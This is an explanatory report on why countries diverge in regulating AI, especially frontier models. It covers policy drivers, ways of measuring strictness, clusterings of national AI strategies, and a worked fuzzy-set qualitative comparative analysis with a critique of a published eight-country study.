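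Some drivers share a name but differ from country to country. National security motivates AI policy in the United States, China and Britain, but Chatham House describes three different concerns. American policy combines huge domestic investment with efforts to hold back China. China's government worries about the stability of its rule, public safety and control over data and models. Britain's defence review treats advanced AI as essential to the country's future armed forces. These concerns call for different rules, so a study that scored all three countries "high" on security would miss a likely cause of divergence.

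Weight is how much a government cares. In autumn 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, responded to growing pressure for a frontier AI law by saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, reports his reasons: Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and its copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. These reasons do not cover models that foreign companies build and British people use.

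Britain's case is also hard to classify. If Britain is less exposed to the danger because nobody builds frontier models there, the driver is weaker in Britain. If Britain is just as exposed but the minister considers the danger less important, the driver has a lower weight. The reasons a minister gives in public may also differ from the ones that decided the matter, as *The Guardian*'s reports on the delayed bill suggest.

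Timing matters because legislatures are not always ready to act. ChatGPT appeared while the EU was negotiating a general AI law, so legislators could add a chapter to it. The US Congress had no comparable bill close to passing. Differences caused by timing should fade if the slower country eventually gets a similar chance to legislate.

Institutions can change a rule after politicians have agreed to introduce one. Japan's governing party first outlined penalties for developers, like those South Korea later adopted, but the penalties disappeared while ministries and their advisers worked on the bill.

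The four explanations predict different things about the gap between two countries.

| What differs | What should happen to the gap | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the driver | It shrinks when we compare countries with equal exposure | Investment, surveys, incidents in each country |
| Weight of the driver | It changes as the driver grows stronger everywhere, even if exposure is equal | Cabinet papers and speeches from before any bill met opposition |
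| Timing | It opens after an event and closes when the slower country gets its chance | Election dates, legislative calendars |
| Institutions | It appears at a particular stage, after similar first proposals | Successive drafts, rules on other subjects |

If B's weight in the earlier example were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same rise in d from 2 to 6 would tighten A's rules by 2 and B's by only 0.4, so the gap would grow by 1.6. The two countries in the invented causal map could diverge in this way while facing identical pressures.

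The reactions to the events of September 2026 show how hard it is to separate these explanations. Within a few days, Amodei called for slower AI development and other chief executives supported him, while governments were still dealing with the Hugging Face attack. Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure* describes three responses. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could help them slow down. In Britain, a parliamentary committee demanded a new law, but the government published no consultation on one. President Trump called the warnings a hoax.

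Everyone had heard the same warnings, so differences in the strength of the warnings don't obviously explain the divergence. If anything, Britain had an extra reason to act, because Anthropic had just declined to submit its Mythos 5.1 model to the AI Security Institute before release, which Mondaq calls a first for a major model. Trump's remark suggests that he gave the warnings little weight, and he made it before any bill could reach him. Timing and institutions also differed. The EU had gained its power to fine developers only weeks earlier, and a British parliamentary committee can only recommend a law. We cannot tell from one episode how much each factor contributed.

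### How far apart are the rules?

Any explanation of divergence needs a measure of it. One source is Digital Policy Alert, an independent database of policy changes that affect the digital economy. In November 2026 it listed 1,756 domestic developments in AI policy and 84 laws and regulations across 19 jurisdictions.

A simple count of "developments" would give equal weight to different kinds of events. Buza and Giardini (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, summarise the database's entries for May 2026, which include a provisional deal to amend the EU's AI Act, Chinese guidance on AI agents, and Canadian privacy authorities' findings about OpenAI. Of these, only the EU deal would change a statute.

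Counting laws alone is also a poor way to measure strictness. Our World in Data warns in *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* that one broad law can matter more than many narrow ones. American states enacted 131 AI laws in 2025 by CCIA's count, while the EU's rules on frontier models are in a single act. By that measure, American states would look far stricter than the EU.

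Countries without an AI statute can also regulate AI through general laws. Legal 500's *Global AI Regulation* (2026) gives the example of hiring software, which may have to comply with employment and discrimination law even in a country with no AI law. General laws matter less for frontier models, because they rarely require developers to test a model before release.

According to the University of Turku comparison, transparency is a recurring concern, with duties in the EU, American states and China. The EU's Code of Practice covers documentation of models and summaries of training data, while China has a filing system for algorithms. The rules are most similar on labelling AI-generated content. Special duties for the largest models are less widespread, and China's main rules on generative AI contain none.

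Countries seem to agree most about deception, which every government can see, and less about dangers that depend on what a future model might do. A shared driver such as the spread of realistic fake images may well explain the common rules on labelling, but it doesn't explain why countries agree less about future dangers.

### What national strategies say about the three blocs

People often sort countries into an American model based on innovation, a European one based on regulation and a Chinese one led by the state. Antoine and Chalmers tested this grouping in *How countries write their AI futures* (2026). They scored the latest national AI strategies of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scoring compares meaning as well as words, so two strategies can score as similar even if they use different vocabulary.

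A clustering method then grouped countries with similar profiles. The table also shows whether each group includes both countries with binding rules on frontier models and countries without them, which Antoine and Chalmers did not check.

| Cluster | Some of its members | With binding rules | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (ethics and regulation) | France, Germany, South Korea, Canada, Saudi Arabia | France, Germany, South Korea | Canada |
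| Growth-oriented (climate and data) | United States, Britain, Australia, Italy, Sweden, Brazil | Italy, Sweden | Britain, Australia |
| Balanced (economic and public) | China, Japan, India, Singapore, Estonia, Greece | China, Estonia, Greece | Japan |
| Low emphasis on all themes | Finland, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates | Finland, Cyprus | Jamaica |

None of the four clusters matches a bloc. EU members appear in all of them, the United States shares a cluster with Bangladesh and Ethiopia, and China shares one with Japan and India. Antoine and Chalmers explain that the familiar labels mix two questions that a government can answer independently: how to govern AI and what it wants AI to achieve.

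This is good evidence against using the three blocs to describe strategies, but we can't infer much about a country's laws from its strategy. All four clusters contain countries with binding rules and countries without them. France and Italy wrote different kinds of strategy but have to enforce the same AI Act. A strategy is also easier to write than a law because it creates no duties and needs no votes from opponents. Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School are separately studying why some governments move from broad principles to concrete commitments.

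A country's place also depends on which document represents it. Antoine and Chalmers used America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, and they note that the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have placed the United States elsewhere.

An earlier Brookings study, *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, rated 34 strategies as high, medium or low on six attributes. Three pairs of countries had identical profiles, one of them France and Serbia. Six attributes with three levels allow 729 profiles, so if countries picked profiles at random, with each equally likely, we would expect fewer than one matching pair among the 561 possible pairs. The small number of matches is therefore no evidence that countries differ more than chance would predict.

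### How fsQCA looks for combinations of causes

Fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis (fsQCA), which the sociologist Charles Ragin developed, looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. Researchers often use it for a dozen or so countries, whereas statistical methods usually need many cases and estimate each factor's effect separately. fsQCA is useful for examining whether a driver matters only in certain settings, for example whether incidents lead to binding rules only where one party controls the legislature.

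Each case gets a score between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs to a set, such as "countries under strong pressure from incidents". A score of 0.9 means almost fully in the set, 0.1 almost fully out, and 0.5 is the point of greatest ambiguity. If a condition is sufficient for an outcome, a case should belong to the outcome set at least as much as to the condition set. Two formulas measure how nearly this holds, where x is the score for the condition and y the score for the outcome:

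consistency = sum of min(x, y) ÷ sum of x

coverage = sum of min(x, y) ÷ sum of y

In this invented example, x is the score for pressure from incidents, y is the score for binding rules, and min(x, y) is the smaller of the two. Consistency measures how reliably the outcome accompanies the condition, and coverage measures how much of the outcome the condition accounts for.

| Country | x | y | min(x, y) |
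|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

Consistency is 1.9/2.1, or 0.90, and coverage is 1.9/2.2, or 0.86. Researchers often require a consistency of at least 0.8 before they call a condition sufficient, so pressure from incidents would meet that threshold.

If every country shared a driver fully, x would be 1 in all four and min(x, y) would equal y each time. Consistency would fall to 2.2/4, or 0.55, and coverage would be 1. The coverage formula is also the test for a necessary condition, one that has to be present for the outcome to occur. A universal driver passes that test perfectly but trivially, because it is present in every country, and it explains none of the difference between A and D.

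fsQCA scores a case on a combination of conditions by taking its lowest score on any of them. A country that scores 0.9 on incidents and 0.3 on a unified government scores 0.3 on having both. Researchers then list every possible combination in a "truth table" and see which ones lead to the outcome.

### Eight countries and three conditions

Sun and Chen (2025), in *Destined for Balance?*, used fsQCA to study why some governments keep central control of AI policy while others share it with local governments, companies and civil society. They compared eight countries on three conditions: high income, strong research and development (R&D), and high ethical risk.

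They measured R&D by articles, patents, AI systems, supercomputers and private investment relative to GDP. Their measure of ethical risk combined government reports of AI incidents with gaps in internet access for women and disadvantaged people, because they reasoned that unequal access produces biased training data. The outcome measure combined national AI strategies and laws, local AI policies, a score for the involvement of non-state groups, and the numbers of open models, datasets and developer communities.

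| Country | High income | Strong R&D | High ethical risk | Decentralized approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| China | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Germany | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| France | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Singapore | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| India | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| Brazil | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Russia | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

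Sun and Chen found that high income with strong R&D leads to a decentralized approach (consistency 0.86, coverage 0.77). A centralized approach results from either high income with weak R&D (consistency 0.86), as in Russia and Brazil, or weak R&D with high ethical risk (consistency 0.90), as in India. They interpret this as strategy, in which governments with strong AI industries leave companies room to keep their lead and governments trying to catch up concentrate scarce resources. Singapore is more centralized than this pattern predicts, and France is less centralized.

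Income explains less here than their summary suggests. It passes the test for a necessary condition with a score of 0.96, but seven of the eight countries score above 0.5 on income, so it is close to being a universal driver. Every country also scores higher on income than on R&D, so its score for having both is just its R&D score. Dropping income from the first combination would therefore change neither the consistency nor the coverage.

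Sun and Chen retested their results with a stricter consistency threshold of 0.85. The paths to centralization survived, but the path to decentralization then also required high ethical risk, and they acknowledge that the original version is not robust. The path changed because the combination of high income, strong R&D and low ethical risk, which describes Germany and Singapore, has a consistency of about 0.82 in the published scores, enough for the original threshold but not the stricter one. Ethical risk therefore becomes part of the explanation at the stricter threshold, which weakens their conclusion that it matters much less than income and R&D.

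China's score matters even more. Sun and Chen rate it the most decentralized of the eight, citing AI plans and rules in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. China's local governments do experiment a great deal, but someone who focused on the Communist Party's control over companies and online content might well put China at the other end of the scale. If its score were 0.03 instead of 0.97, the consistency of the path to decentralization would fall from 0.86 to 0.63, and the result would no longer hold.

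Both exceptions are also close to a cut-off, the raw value that researchers choose to score as 0.5. Sun and Chen set the cut-off for decentralization at 0.137, and France's value is 0.154. They set the one for R&D at 0.099, and Singapore's value is 0.120. Raising these cut-offs to 0.16 and 0.125 would classify France as centralized and Singapore as weak in R&D, so both would fit the pattern.

The condition and the outcome also overlap. A country with a large AI industry will develop more systems, which raises its R&D score, and will probably release more open models, which raises its decentralization score. Some of the association would therefore appear even if R&D had no influence on how governments regulate.

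For frontier AI, the larger problem is that Sun and Chen measure how decentralized a country's approach to AI policy is, not whether its rules bind developers. Germany and France have different scores although the same AI Act governs general-purpose models in both. China and the United States have the two most decentralized approaches in the table, yet China has binding national rules and the United States has voluntary ones. Sun and Chen may have found something about who takes part in AI policy, but their results cannot explain why one country binds developers and another does not.

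Filgueiras had already used fsQCA to study how political regimes affect AI policy in a larger group of 30 developing countries. Authoritarian countries did better at developing AI. That outcome is also different from regulation, since a government could do well on it with strict rules or with none.

### What statistical comparisons have found

Cross-national statistics on the adoption of AI rules are scarce. *Exploring National Artificial Intelligence Policy Trajectories Through Democracy* (McIlvaney, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at McMaster University, tested whether a country's level of democracy predicts its AI policies. The thesis counted the policies of 69 countries in an OECD database, divided into governance, guidance and regulation, financial support, and other incentives, and compared the counts with an expert-based index of electoral democracy.

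None of the results was statistically significant. More democratic countries tended to have fewer policies in the "guidance and regulation" category, but McIlvaney treats this pattern as exploratory, and it could easily be due to chance.

Democracy may still have an effect despite a result like this. With 69 countries, a simple correlation has an 80% chance of reaching significance only if the true correlation is about 0.33 or more, so a modest effect would often go unnoticed. The 69 countries also provide less evidence than 69 independent cases would, because many are EU members with a common AI law and others have copied from each other. The count also gives a statute with heavy fines the same value as a page of guidance.

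Democracy is unlikely to explain why countries regulate frontier AI differently. South Korea, Japan, Britain and the EU's members are all democracies, yet their approaches differ, and China, which is not a democracy, has rules that bind companies as the EU's do.

In larger datasets, one driver can be a proxy for another. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) estimates how exposed each country's economy is to frontier AI and compares this with how much people there use it. Exposure alone predicts adoption well in three separate datasets, but it adds essentially nothing once the analysis includes national income and the share of white-collar jobs. The study covers AI use rather than regulation, but anyone who finds that exposed countries pass more AI laws would have to rule out the possibility that these countries are simply richer, with larger governments that pass more laws on everything.

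American states offer a better comparison in some ways, because they share a constitution, a national news media and a federal government. Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* covers every AI bill introduced in the states from January 2023 to October 2025 and examines what encourages or hinders such bills.

A follow-up, Brookings' *Analyzing the passage of state level AI bills*, recalls an earlier finding that introducing bills is very different from passing them. In 2025, bills against sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material were the most numerous, but none had become law when Brookings did its analysis. Employment was the only area in which governors had signed a significant share. A driver that gets legislators to propose bills may therefore do little to get them passed, and a study that counts only enacted laws would miss its effect. The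 states are a good place to study AI legislation in general, but very few of these bills concerned frontier developers, and states have enacted only three frontier laws.

### Too few frontier laws, and they keep changing

A study limited to frontier AI would have six main cases of binding rules: the EU, China, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois. Fewer than six are independent, because New York and Illinois borrowed from California. Even with three conditions, Sun and Chen's eight countries fill only five of the eight possible combinations. Adding five more conditions, for incidents, industry pressure, public opinion, timing and institutions, would give 256 combinations. Most would be empty, and the researcher would have to guess what governments in those situations would do.

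Comparisons should include jurisdictions without binding rules, because a condition found in all six cases may be just as common there. But those jurisdictions are in very different situations. Britain's government has put off a bill it promised, Australia's has promised one for 2027, and many others have never considered one.

Rules also change while researchers are studying them. Sun and Chen counted the laws in force in December 2024 and published their article in October 2025. They state that the United States has no executive order governing AI, but Biden's order was in force on their cut-off date. By the time the article appeared, Trump had revoked that order and issued his own, and California's governor had signed SB 53 a few days before publication. Such changes could make a model that correctly explained the rules of 2024 look wrong by 2026, or make a failed one look right by accident.

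Prabhakar and colleagues deal with this by scoring dated versions of each jurisdiction's policies and recording the documents and evidence behind each score. Their current version stops at 15 August 2026, six weeks before the White House Accord. They do not test what caused the differences, and a single snapshot cannot show when a gap between two countries changed. If researchers repeated the scoring every few months, they could see whether the gap opened after an incident, widened as pressure grew or closed after an election.
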